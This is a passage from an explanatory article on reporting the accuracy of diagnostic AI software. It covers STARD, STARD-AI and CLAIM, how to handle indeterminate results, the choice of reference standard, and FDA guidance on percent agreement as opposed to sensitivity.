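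Cohen and colleagues add that when a study uses several standards, its authors should specify which patients received which. They also describe how authors can show the possible range of accuracy when some results are indeterminate, by counting all of these results first as errors by the program and then as correct. If 10 of 100 results are indeterminate and the program is right about 81 of the other 90, its accuracy is between 81% and 91%. Leaving out the 10 would give 90%, close to the top of that range.

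Item 23 may be the most useful, because readers need the counts to apply the correction formulas. Many authors don't publish these counts. Parkash and colleagues left 37 of their 73 studies out of the pooled analysis because they could not reconstruct the table of counts, and Gatta and colleagues left out 9 of 27.

STARD specifies what authors must report but not how they must conduct a study. Cohen and colleagues say, for instance, that the item on blinding is meant to inform readers, not to tell researchers whether to blind. A study that uses one doctor's opinion as the reference standard can still satisfy all 30 items.

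STARD 2015 also has no item on how developers trained the program, so a reader may not learn that the training and test labels came from the same people. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published an extension for AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide for dental researchers, the extension adds items on where the dataset came from, how people annotated it, how the algorithm was developed and how it was tested on outside data. These details should often show whether a program could have learned the standard's mistakes.

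Jayakumar and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a program may wrongly seem inadequate if its training labels differ greatly from the standard used to test it. This worry is fair if the labels and the standard describe different target conditions, as when developers train a program to find visible nodules and researchers test it on all lung cancers. But if both describe the same disease and the test standard is better, the low score is more accurate than a score based on the training labels would be.

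Studies of medical images can also follow CLAIM, a checklist by Tejani and colleagues that discourages the term "ground truth". Authors who follow it define and justify the reference standard, state who labelled the images and their qualifications, and report how much the labellers disagreed. The level of disagreement is especially useful because if two labellers have a kappa of 0.4, a program's score against either of them can't precisely measure how well it detects disease.

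### Sensitivity or percent agreement?

Under 2007 statistical guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests and diagnostic software, manufacturers may report sensitivity and specificity only if they compared their product with a reference standard. If they compared it with some other method, they should report *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* instead.

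Positive and negative percent agreement are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the program scores 78.5% and 93.0% against the comparison method, whichever terms the manufacturer uses.

The change of name matters because agreement can be calculated against either method. The program flagged 1,400 people, and the comparison method also classified 769 of them as positive. Positive percent agreement is therefore 55% when calculated against the program, instead of 78.5% when calculated against the comparison method. Neither figure shows which method was right when they disagreed. Overall agreement is 91.6% either way, but like overall accuracy, it is a poor summary when disease is rare.

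Mermel writes that whether a method qualifies as a reference standard depends on "opinion and practice within the medical, laboratory, and regulatory community". The method can be an accepted gold standard or, if there is none, a substitute closely tied to the patient's outcome. The trial of the eye program IDx-DR had good grounds for reporting its results as sensitivity, because a separate reading centre graded wider photographs and OCT scans. The grounds are much weaker when three radiologists label the same X-rays that the program reads. In the Seoul study, the program's 94.6% against the majority vote would be better described as positive percent agreement with a panel, and its 82.6% against pathology as sensitivity.

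The FDA guidance also advises against discrepant analysis. Calling the result "agreement" would not help, since the retesting inflates agreement as well.

Correct terms are of limited use if the manufacturer doesn't describe the comparison. A third of the datasets used to measure the accuracy of approved eye-image software had no reported number of graders. Without that number, a buyer can't tell whether a reported sensitivity of 90% means that the software finds 90% of eye disease or agrees with one grader 90% of the time.
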